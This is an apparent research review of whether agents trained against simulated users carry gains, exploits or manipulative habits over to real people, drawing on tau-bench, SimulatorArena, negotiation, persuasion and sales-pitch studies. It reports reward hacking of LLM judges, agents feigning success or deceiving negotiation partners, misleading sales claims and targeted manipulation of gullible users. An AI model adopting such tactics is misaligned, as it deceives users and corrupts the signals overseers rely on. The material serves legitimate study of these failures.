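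The way Zhou and colleagues screened their human conversations may matter more. GPT-5 rated how well participants had followed their instructions and answered the survey, and they kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reviewer had accepted. If it tended to reject people who departed from their instructions, the remaining participants would be more orderly than real customers, and the true gap would again be larger than the measured one.

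### Simulated users as judges

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey about the agent. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the same questions about the same conversations, and it rated the experience much more favorably. Its ratings of whether the agent seemed human, a question with three possible answers, were higher by 1.11 points, or 55% of the scale. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, and its answers about using the agent again were also more favorable. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did.

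An agent can exploit a judge's generosity only if that generosity depends on what the agent does, for example if the judge gives higher scores to agents that sound warm. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the group's average, so adding the same bonus to every conversation has no effect on what the agent learns. The published averages don't show whether GPT-5.1's generosity depended on the agent's behavior.

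Tau-bench's automatic check, which an agent's manner can't influence, also agreed poorly with people. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were nearly the same for passed and failed runs.

This doesn't prove that the check was usually wrong. Customers can't see the database, so an agent that sounds competent can give them a false impression, as in the Cambridge telephone experiment. Some of the disagreement also comes from requests that the company's rules forbid. An agent that correctly refuses such a request passes the check but leaves the customer without what they wanted. Neither measure is safe to train on alone, because customers' opinions can reward an agent for sounding successful, and the database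 check doesn't reward it for treating customers well.

Simulated ratings look better if the aim is to compare assistants. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents and then rated them. They had GPT-4o play the user in matching conversations and, in a separate role, rate the results. They then averaged the human and simulated ratings within 27 groups, such as one assistant on problems of one difficulty, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if people and the simulation put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

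| Conversations that GPT-4o rated | Mathematics | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with people | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated, basic instructions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated, with a profile of the user | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The judge agreed well with people when it read real conversations, so most of the drop in agreement under the basic simulation came from how the simulated user behaved. In mathematics, the simulated user wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote about 16. Adding a profile that described traits such as how long a person's messages were and how they gave feedback reduced this to 24 words and recovered much of the agreement.

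However, Dou and colleagues took each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. A developer with a new product has no such conversations and may get results closer to the middle row. Any judge's accuracy on a single conversation is also limited. When two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 85.3% of the time.

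The difference between how well simulated users match people as speakers and as judges is clearest in search. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied a simulated user that talks to a search system and judges whether the retrieved passages are relevant. As a judge, it ranked twelve search systems much as human assessors at the US standards institute NIST had. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.66 on one year's test collection and 0.91 on each of the next two. The agreement did not depend on giving the simulator a personality.

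As a speaker, the same simulator was far from human. Its messages averaged 37.5 words, against 12.8 for the users in the collection, and its queries hardly ever found the passages that those users' queries found. This made the search system look much better than it was. On the 2024 collection, users' own queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On 57% of exactly those turns, the simulator's query did find something relevant. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, the system's effectiveness appeared to be 0.15 when it was really 0.02. The bias was undetectable on an easier collection, so it appeared where real users were struggling most. (The organizers of the collections had written the "real" messages themselves, so these are only a substitute for records of ordinary searches.)

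### Why a correct ranking doesn't rule out exploits

It may seem that a simulator which ranks agents correctly must be good enough to train them. This doesn't follow, because a ranking test and a training run examine different behavior. For a policy π, write

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. The simulator ranks a set of agents correctly if e is about the same for all of them, however large it is. Training looks for whatever policy has the highest J_sim, and one way to find it is to look for behavior that makes e large. With invented numbers:

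| Agent | J_real | Error | J_sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +0.15 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.75 |
| C after more training, reports refunds it never issued | 0.30 | +0.55 | 0.85 |

The simulator ranks agents A, B and C in the same order as people do, a rank correlation of 1. None of the three claims to have issued refunds that it hasn't, so the test can't show that the simulated customer would believe such claims. Training that starts from C can lead the agent to exploit this and make it worse than A.

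The agents in the ranking studies resemble A, B and C. SimulatorArena's human comparison used nine existing assistants, none of them trained against its simulator, and AutoSim's twelve search systems were combinations of standard parts. Good agreement on such sets is useful evidence for choosing among existing products, but weak evidence about what would happen if somebody optimized a new one against the same simulator.

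Training also depends on finer distinctions than a ranking test usually does, because the attempts that GRPO compares are often nearly equal in quality. AutoSim's judge was less dependable with similar systems. Among the six most similar, its agreement with the human assessors fell to 0.33 on the 2023 collection, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance, but remained at 0.87 on the 2024 collection.

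### Simulators built to behave more like people

The simplest remedy is to instruct the simulator to behave more realistically. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, object to mistakes and show frustration. It was polite in 28% of turns, down from 44% and closer to the human rate of 11%. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, up from 7% and further from the human rate of 6%, and it showed no more emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so better instructions might still work, but it shows that correcting some behaviors can make others worse.

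Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar limit in search. They trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and measured its AUC, which is 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it separates them perfectly. None of their prompts brought the AUC below about 0.85. Fine-tuning a small model on real messages lowered it to 0.45. Three people who compared real and simulated dialogues spotted the prompted simulator in at least 28 of 30 cases, and the fine-tuned one in no more than 11.

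The more realistic simulator also gave a more accurate estimate of the search system's performance. It found a relevant passage on only 14% of the turns where real users found none, and its remaining overestimate was too small to distinguish from zero. Shortening the messages alone, with a prompt that made them even shorter than people's, removed only about a third of the error, presumably because the content of the simulator's requests still differed from people's.

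Prompts can do much better if researchers optimize them against human data. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes many different personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a customer worried about privacy. A language model repeatedly rewrote this program. Each version scored higher if a classifier rated its simulated users as more human and if, as a group, they covered the range of behavior found in real conversations. The second condition addresses a weakness of the User-Sim Index, which compares averages and so can't detect when every simulated customer behaves like the average one.

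On retail tasks, the average of the four behavioral scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. Human reviewers took the new simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, about as often as they recognized real people, and the standard simulator 46.5% of the time. (The researchers also trained agents with these personas, with results that belong with the other training studies.)

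The method worked less well on WildChat conversations. The classifier rated optimized and real users almost equally human, with average scores of 0.990 and 0.989, but the optimized users' behavioral overlap with people was only 49.7, against 81.4 for real users. The search had exploited the classifier, just as an agent can exploit a simulator, without reproducing much of what people do.

The most ambitious attempt so far comes from the group that devised the index. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chats with AI systems, online discussions and psychology experiments. They then used reinforcement learning on 23 tests of human-like behavior to create specialized models, and combined these into OSIM-8B, a single model with 8 billion parameters. They had not trained it on tau-bench's customer-service conversations.

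| Measure | People | OSIM-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B-Instruct | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 46.4 | 45.1 | 50.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 74.3 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 79.7 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 93.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| Calibration error | 0.081 | 0.255 | 0.119 | 0.293 | 0.140 |
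| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 62.0 |

OSIM-8B almost matched people on error reaction and did well on information. Overall, it only equaled the best role-playing simulator, a much larger model, and scored four points higher than Qwen3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of the same size. Its communication style differed from people's about as much as DeepSeek's did.

Calibration error is the most important figure for training an agent with OSIM-8B. The agent's success rate with OSIM-8B differed from its success rate with people by about 25 points on average, twice the difference for DeepSeek. Even if a simulated customer expresses frustration as often as people do, the agent can succeed or fail on different tasks than it would with people.

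Training the simulator also produced reward hacking. In a test of social skills, where a language model judged the conversations, the simulated people began to insert remarks aimed at the judge, such as a claim that their relationship deserved a perfect score. The researchers detected this in 20% to 25% of cases. In another test, the judge subtracted points for errors, and the model learned to give replies such as "I'm fine," which contain almost nothing to get wrong. The researchers changed the scoring rule in the second test and added a penalty for remarks aimed at the judge. The penalty brought the detected rate close to zero, but it could not act on any manipulation that the detector missed.

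## Do gains made against simulated users carry over to people?

Gains made against simulated users sometimes carry over to people. In the best-controlled test, training with a role-playing simulator produced no gain that people noticed, while training with a fine-tuned simulator produced a modest one. Two other studies found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did well with people, but they made different comparisons. All of these studies measured how good the assistants were overall, and none counted a particular exploit first with simulated users and then with people. They are therefore better evidence about whether gains are lost than about whether exploits persist.

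### Four simulated users for one assistant

Suh and colleagues started with a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained a separate copy with each of four simulated users. They built all four from the same larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

- *Basic role-play.* The model receives a goal and instructions to act like a typical user, who is vague at first, makes little effort and sometimes gets things wrong. It writes every message, including the first.
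- *Role-play with real openings.* The instructions are the same, but the first message comes from a real person's conversation with ChatGPT.
- *Role-play with personas.* This version also uses real openings, and its instructions describe different kinds of user, such as an impatient one or a careless typist.
- *Fine-tuned.* The researchers trained the model further on the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat. It learned to predict each message from the user's goal and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would stop writing. It also uses real openings.

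When the researchers replayed recorded conversations, the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped where the real user had, while the role-playing simulators almost never did. Standard role-playing simulators therefore behave much like the simulated customer who never leaves in the worked example of the pushy shop agent. In this study, a five-round limit ended the conversations anyway.

The two judges considered how well the assistant met the user's goal and how useful and clear it was. Each training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

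### What people preferred

The 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they chose the better of the two assistants' replies, explained why, and continued the conversation from that reply.

Win rates against the untrained assistant were 50.6% after basic role-play training (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%) and 58.1% after training with the fine-tuned simulator (54.3% to 61.8%). Basic role-play training may still have helped, since its interval extends to nearly 55%.

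The study's format may also have hidden some effects. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so both assistants were soon responding to a history that the other had partly written. If one assistant asked a useful question, the other also benefited from the answer. A habit that helps or annoys people only over several turns would therefore be hard to detect.

The human test also compared the fine-tuned simulator with the weakest of the three role-playing simulators. Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. The assistant writes only the last reply, and language models not used in training check it against about 11 requirements. They repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

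| Simulated user in training | Requirements met, 3B assistant | Wins against untrained, 3B assistant | Requirements met, 1.5B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – | 33.5% |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 36.1% |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | 37.8% |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% | 42.9% |

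For the 3B assistant, real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between basic role-play and the fine-tuned simulator, so the difference people noticed may come partly from the openings. Participants never used the two better assistants trained with role-play, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to those.

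Using a bigger model to play the user didn't close the gap. When Qwen3-32B role-played users with personas, 59.2% of requirements were met, a difference from 57.7% that could be due to chance. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter simulator raised the result from 61.5% to 64.8%. Apparently, a stronger model learns more from records of real users but isn't any more like them when it only has instructions.

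The choice of simulator mattered most for the kind of task the participants did. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the basic role-play simulator by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but the differences in mathematics and coding were not significant. A human study of coding help might therefore have found little difference among these assistants.

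Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It practiced writing the next reply in recorded conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench, it won 57% to 63% of comparisons with the role-play-trained assistants and tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also asks for a single reply to a recorded conversation. Bias in the judges can't fully explain why the role-play-trained assistants did worse, since the same judges scored the more successful assistants during training.

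### How much of the gain transferred between simulators

The cross-simulator test used the training judges and changed only the simulated user. Scores are out of 100.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
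| Role-play, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Basic role-play training added 20 points with the simulator used in training and 12 with the fine-tuned simulator. So roughly 60% of the gain carried over to an unfamiliar simulator, but no gain was detectable with people. The comparison is rough because high scores are easier to get with some simulated users than with others.

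The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations from a different period, mostly with newer ChatGPT models. The persona-trained assistant trailed the best assistant by only 2.2 points when tested with the first fine-tuned simulator, but by 6.0 points with the second. A developer who had tested it only with the first would have overestimated its robustness.

The same untrained assistant, scored by the same judges, got 7.6 points more with the basic role-playing user than with the fine-tuned one. An assistant seems to look more helpful when the user is clear and cooperative. Training could therefore reward replies that make the simulated user sound satisfied, even if they don't help more. The study doesn't report a test of this.

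When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it also widened its lead over the one trained on role-play with real openings as conversations went on. Both assistants scored lower in later turns, but the role-play-trained one's scores fell faster. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the gap stayed about the same, presumably because that simulator's follow-up messages never became harder to deal with. With people, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to win more often in later turns, but there were too few comparisons at each turn to confirm the trend.

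Basic role-play training helped less as the tests became less like the training. The table below, calculated from the published results, compares its benefit with that of the fine-tuned simulator.

| Test | Gain from basic role-play | Gain from fine-tuned simulator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second fine-tuned simulator, training judges | 11.9 points | 21.7 points | 55% |
| WildBench, new judges | 2.5 points | 10.4 points | 24% |
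| People (win rate above 50%) | 0.6 points | 8.1 points | 7% |

The last ratio is very uncertain. It would be about 60% if the true win rate with people were at the upper end of its confidence interval. The judges and the task both change between the first two rows, so these figures can't separate the judges' bias from the simulator's flaws.

Participants' comments suggest that both the simulated users and the judges shaped how the assistants wrote. People liked the role-play-trained assistant's complete drafts and tidy structure, but often called it stiff and complained about its bullet points. They found the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator more personal and more attentive to context, though some thought it too long or too literary. The untrained assistant was brief and direct, but could lose track of earlier details. The judges are the likelier cause of the extra length,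 because both trained assistants had the same judges and language models are known to favor long answers when judging. Participants often described the role-play-trained assistant as stiff but not the others, which points to its simulated user as the cause. This evidence comes only from written comments, and the researchers didn't count bullet points or measure stiffness.

### A smaller difference in a second experiment

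A later experiment found much less difference between the two kinds of simulator. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with simulated users built from a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B. They also tested it on WildBench, with a different judge. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing simulator, and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned simulator.

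Role-play training achieved 93% of the gain from training with the fine-tuned simulator. In the earlier experiment, the same assistant achieved 28% with basic role-play and 60% with personas. Naous and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the earlier ones. The ranking is the same, but the difference between the two simulators is so small that another training run could reverse it.

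One possible reason is that the judge scored every reply, whereas Suh and colleagues gave one score to the whole conversation. An assistant scored on each reply depends less on what the simulated user does next. This is a guess, because the experiments also used different models as simulators and judges. No people used the assistants in the second experiment. The two experiments suggest that fine-tuned simulators are at least as good for training as role-playing ones, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the rest of the training method.

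Naous and colleagues also built a simulated user that rates each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 5 before replying, which removes the need for a separate judge. The assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4% of the requirements, the best result in the study. But when the researchers had this simulator rate 909 real conversations, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing simulator of the same size. With agreement this weak, an assistant could earn higher ratings from the simulated user in many ways that real users don't care about.

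### An agent that got worse with more training

Zeng and colleagues rewarded their customer-service agent for bringing a company's database closer to the correct final state. They didn't use a language model as a judge, so the agent couldn't raise its score merely by sounding helpful. It could still exploit the simulated customer, for example by phrasing questions in a way that drew extra hints from the model playing that role.

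In the experiment described earlier, the two training runs differed only in the simulated customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The agent trained at 0.1, where the customer's replies are nearly deterministic, earned higher rewards throughout training, but its retail score with GPT-4.1 peaked and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 avoided this fall.

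A developer who looked only at training rewards would have chosen the worse agent and kept training it after it had started to deteriorate.

Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking." That is plausible, but the agent may instead have had too little variety in its practice. If the simulated customer always responds the same way, the agent could become worse at handling unfamiliar replies without exploiting anything. Transcripts could distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the agent had learned to fish for hints, but the published analysis reports only scores.

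No people took part, so real customers could give a different result. In the earlier restaurant study by Kreyssig and colleagues, policies that failed more than half the time with an unfamiliar simulator succeeded in about 90% of conversations with people. GPT-4.1 might likewise be a harsher test than people.

The same problem makes the study's main result harder to interpret. The best agent solved 79.5% of tasks on tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, close to the 80.0% listed for GPT-5. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the agent's training and its test, while GPT-4.1 played the customer in GPT-5's test. The researchers trained this agent at the higher temperature, which makes a large overestimate less likely, but a test with a different model as the customer would have been more convincing.

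### More varied simulated users

Raising the temperature is an easy way to do domain randomization, the practice of varying the training environment so widely that real conditions fall within what the agent has seen. It varies the wording of a simulated customer's requests, but the customer may still be patient and cooperative every time. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding different models, interruptions and personas.

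Personas alone may not add much. On WildBench, the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with personas won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained only on real openings, no better than chance. The automatically written personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* appear to work better. *MIMESIS* reports that training on conversations with them made agents more robust.

*MIMESIS* trains a 9-billion-parameter user simulator on real users' messages and on users' own reports of what they were thinking during a conversation. It then rewards the simulator for reproducing 13 kinds of difficult behavior at suitable moments, such as judging the agent by unstated criteria, repeatedly adding requirements, or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

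One study compared agents trained with a new user simulator and agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The tasks followed *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight environments in which an agent must, for example, guess what the user is thinking of, work out their travel preferences or handle a customer-service request. The agents had not seen three of the eight in training. Across nine user models that were also new to both agents, the agent trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5 and the agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The advantage ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points.

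When GPT-5.6 played the user, the agent trained with the purpose-built simulator scored 31.1 and the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.9, even though the latter had trained with a more similar user model. Training with the purpose-built simulator evidently gave the agent skills that weren't specific to that simulator. The lower score doesn't show that the agent trained with GPT-5.5 had learned exploits, since a more demanding user may simply give better practice.

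A further training step increased the average to 31.1. After each exchange, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent could have done better. Training made the agent more likely to use the words it would have favored after reading the note. Because the training signal depends partly on the simulator's imagined thoughts, errors in those thoughts could teach the agent bad habits. The improvement under all nine user models suggests that the thoughts were more helpful than misleading.

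The reported comparison of trained agents uses only simulated users, which may all be easier to deal with than people. In a separate test on tau-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time with each of three leading commercial models as the user, compared with 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the developers reused that figure, part of the difference comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. With purpose-built simulators, the success rate was within about 10 points of 63.6%, but some of these simulators were too hard and others too easy.

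### Two studies with good results from people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to train an assistant to work with users instead of immediately answering every request. They used GPT-4o-mini as a role-playing simulator and started from Llama-3.1-8B. A conversation's score was

score = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J

where S measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, tokens is the amount of text, λ sets the penalty for length, and J is a language model's rating of how engaging and interactive the conversation was, from 0 to 1. To score a single reply, the researchers simulated several ways in which the conversation might continue and averaged the results. A clarifying question could therefore earn a high score even though it produced nothing immediately.

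In simulated work on documents, the best version of the assistant trained for collaboration doubled the interactivity rating from 0.46 to 0.92. The document's similarity to the target text rose only from 32.2 to 36.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then had 201 people write documents with either this assistant or ones without the collaborative training. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the collaboratively trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time.

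This seems to conflict with the 50.6% result, especially since Suh and colleagues reused Wu and colleagues' instructions for the role-playing user, a helpfulness rubric from their study, and much of their procedure for testing with people. The difference in rewards most plausibly explains the different outcomes. Wu and colleagues penalized length and rewarded interaction, while Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness as judged by language models. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with the role-playing user became thorough and stiff, which a length penalty might have prevented.

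*CollabLLM* also used a larger assistant from a different model family, and different training algorithms. Its participants worked with one assistant at a time, so an early question could help that assistant later in the conversation without also helping a competing one. They rated their overall satisfaction instead of choosing between replies.

Wu and colleagues showed that a complete training method based on role-play can produce an assistant that people like better. They didn't train a version with a more realistic simulator, so their study can't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated user, or whether a fine-tuned simulator would have produced more.

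*UserRL* instead compares how trained models perform with real and simulated users. Qian and colleagues found that their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better with real users in some evaluations, which they attribute to people's cooperative guidance. In those evaluations, J_real was higher than J_sim, so the gap was negative.

This differs from the results on tau-bench, where general-purpose simulators were easier for agents than people were. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. When the agent has to guess an object the user has in mind, a person can offer a hint if the agent is stuck, while a simulated user may answer only the question asked. In customer service, a person can forget an order number or misread the task, which a simulated customer seldom does.

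A high success rate with people also doesn't show that training caused it. In a hypothetical case, training raises an agent's success rate with simulated users from 40% to 60%, but its success rate with people stays at 70%. The trained agent does better with people than in simulation, even though none of the gain carried over. Measuring the transfer would require the same people to use the untrained agent too.

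### Lost gains and surviving habits

If a gain doesn't carry over to people, that alone doesn't show that a harmful habit has. In these studies, no trained assistant did detectably worse with people than its untrained version. The only agent that clearly got worse was trained with a near-deterministic customer, and a language model also played the customer when that agent was tested.

The stiff, heavily structured style of the role-play-trained assistant is the best candidate for a habit that carried over to real users, because participants noticed it in their conversations. To show that it was a simulator exploit, researchers would have to find that role-play training made it more common and that it raised the score with simulated users but not people's preference. The first part is fairly easy to test because Suh and colleagues have released their trained assistants and simulators. Researchers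 could count headings and bullet points in each assistant's replies to the same messages, then remove the formatting and see how the scores changed.

By contrast, the assistant in *CollabLLM* learned to ask questions and make suggestions with a simulated user who was always willing to respond, and real users described its questions and suggestions as insightful in their comments. A habit learned with an unrealistically patient simulated user can therefore still be useful to people.

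As on tau-bench, participants in the study by Suh and colleagues weren't free to leave the way real customers are, because they were paid $10 for completing the task and had to continue for at least five turns. A habit that drives people away could therefore go undetected both in training and in this kind of test.

The assistants that people used in these three studies were also small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues varied the size of the simulator much more than the size of the assistant, so their results don't show whether a larger assistant would behave the same way. A larger assistant might already handle vague or impatient people well, so training with an unrealistic simulator might harm it less. It might also be better at learning what a particular simulator rewards. The agent that did worse with a new customer had 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't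 confined to the smallest models.

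## Do pushy and manipulative tactics learned in training survive with real people?

Pushy tactics learned in training apparently survived with real people in at least one experiment. In 2017, negotiation agents that practiced against a model of a human partner learned to bargain harder, kept doing so with people, and reached fewer deals. Later studies of persuasion and manipulation each leave out part of the comparison between behavior in training and behavior with real people.

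Good evidence would show that a tactic becomes more common as an agent trains on a simulated partner and that the same agent then uses it with people, and would include a measurement of its effect on them.

### Negotiators who repeated their demands

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of negotiators divided a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. The items were worth 10 points in total to each negotiator, but neither knew how the other valued them. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

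The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used a fixed copy of it as the simulated partner. They improved on the imitation agent with reinforcement learning, using the agent's points as the reward, and with planning, which doesn't change the weights. When planning, the agent drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score.

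| Agent | Score with the model | Deals with the model | Score with people | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points with the model but lowered it by 0.4 with people, as we would expect if the agent had learned to exploit the simulator. The agent that combined both methods got much better terms when it reached a deal with a person, but 43% of its negotiations failed, so its average score was no better than the imitation agent's. Its human partners averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the imitation agent's partners.

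Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal also works better than imitation with people. The agent that combined reinforcement learning and planning did outscore its human partners, but only the agent that used planning without reinforcement learning had a higher average score than the imitation agent.

The simulated partner had learned from real negotiations, about a fifth of which had failed. Yet it agreed more often with agents that bargained harder, while people agreed with them less often. Perhaps few of the recorded negotiators had pressed as hard as the trained agents, so the model had little chance to learn how people respond to that pressure. The fine-tuned simulators described earlier could have the same problem, since records of ordinary conversations may not show how people react to tactics that an agent invents in training.

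The agents that pursued points often just rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked better on the model than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in. The agents also tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated human partners. They may have learned that these words helped an offer succeed, because in the recorded negotiations the words usually came at the end and seldom led to more bargaining. Some deception did work on people. In one published conversation, the agent pretended to want books that were worthless to it, gave them up as a "compromise," and scored the full 10 points.

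This study comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It measured the outcome for people, and the combined agent negotiated with them for longer than the imitation agent did (7.2 turns against 5.3), which fits the description of harder bargaining. But the researchers didn't count repeated demands before and after training. They also describe the tactics of trained and planning agents together, so some of the behavior came from planning. But training must have contributed, because reinforcement learning cut the rate of deals with people by 9 points on its own and by 15 when added to planning. The published comparison gives no margins of error. The participants thought they were negotiating with another person and might have treated a machine differently.

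### Real and simulated donors

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested the same persuasion agents with people and with simulated donors. Each agent asked for a donation of up to $2 to Save the Children. Fifteen people held nine conversations each and could keep whatever they didn't give. GPT-3.5 played a philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or skeptical donor in 400 conversations per agent.

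The main agent, Hindsight RL, learned by reinforcement learning from a mixture of real and simulated conversations. One language model found weak moments in real fundraising conversations and suggested better lines. A second model then simulated how the conversation would have continued. Ordinary language models made the simulated donors too agreeable, so the researchers fine-tuned the second model on real conversations, sometimes using only the least successful quarter.

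| Agent | How it worked | Reward with people | Reward with simulated donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight RL | Reinforcement learning on real and imagined conversations | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Zero-shot RL | Reinforcement learning on conversations GPT-3.5 invented from scratch | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| ProCoT | GPT-3.5, prompted to choose a strategy at each turn | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| GDP-Zero | GPT-3.5, prompted to search ahead | 0.42 | 0.35 |
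| Rejection fine-tuning | Imitation of the most successful conversations, including imagined ones | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitation of the most successful real conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Human and simulated donors both ranked the two reinforcement-learning agents highest. People ranked the two prompted agents next, above the two imitators, while simulated donors reversed that order. The rank correlation between the human and simulated rankings is 0.54.

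Hong and colleagues say that the prompted agents gave up too easily, while agents without reinforcement learning either became too aggressive after a refusal or failed to change their approach. The simulated donors may therefore have tolerated persistence better than people did. But half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or skeptical, a larger share than among the human participants, so giving up early may just have lowered rewards more in simulation. Chance could also explain much of the change in the agents' ranking. No agent had more than 45 conversations with people, and the rewards varied widely (standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.75). The main agent's lead over the runner-up was 0.21 with simulated donors and a negligible 0.05 with people.

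The study measured donations from people but didn't count the use of pressure tactics before or after training, so it can show that simulated and real donors reward different agents, but not that a particular tactic persisted.

### Sales pitches that people preferred

Some tactics could survive because real people can't check a claim any better than a simulated customer can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches for electronics and instructed them to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers who chose between two pitches, and the trained models learned from the winning pitch.

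The benefit of training carried over almost completely to people. Simulated customers preferred the pitches of one trained Llama model to those of its untrained version 55.9% of the time, and 38 real people did so in 56.2% of 925 choices.

The evidence that this model became more dishonest is weaker. An automated check found misrepresentation in 2.28% of its pitches before training and 2.60% after, an increase of three or four pitches among 1,024 products. These rates are averages of three runs of the check, two of which found identical rates before and after training. Training with customers described by age, income and similar traits produced a clearer increase, from 2.44% to 3.58%, but people didn't rate those pitches.

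The human test also covered only 49 products. At a rate of 2.6%, about one of the trained model's pitches would have been misleading, which is too few to show whether false claims helped persuade anyone. Participants never received the products, so they couldn't be disappointed by them. The test shows that people liked the trained model's pitches, but it provides little evidence about the deception.

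### Manipulation aimed at a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides much stronger evidence that training on simulated users can produce manipulation. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, simulated users told a therapist chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of responsible advice, but some, whom the researchers call "gameable," approved if the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot also saw a background description of each user, which hinted that the user was either gullible or independent.

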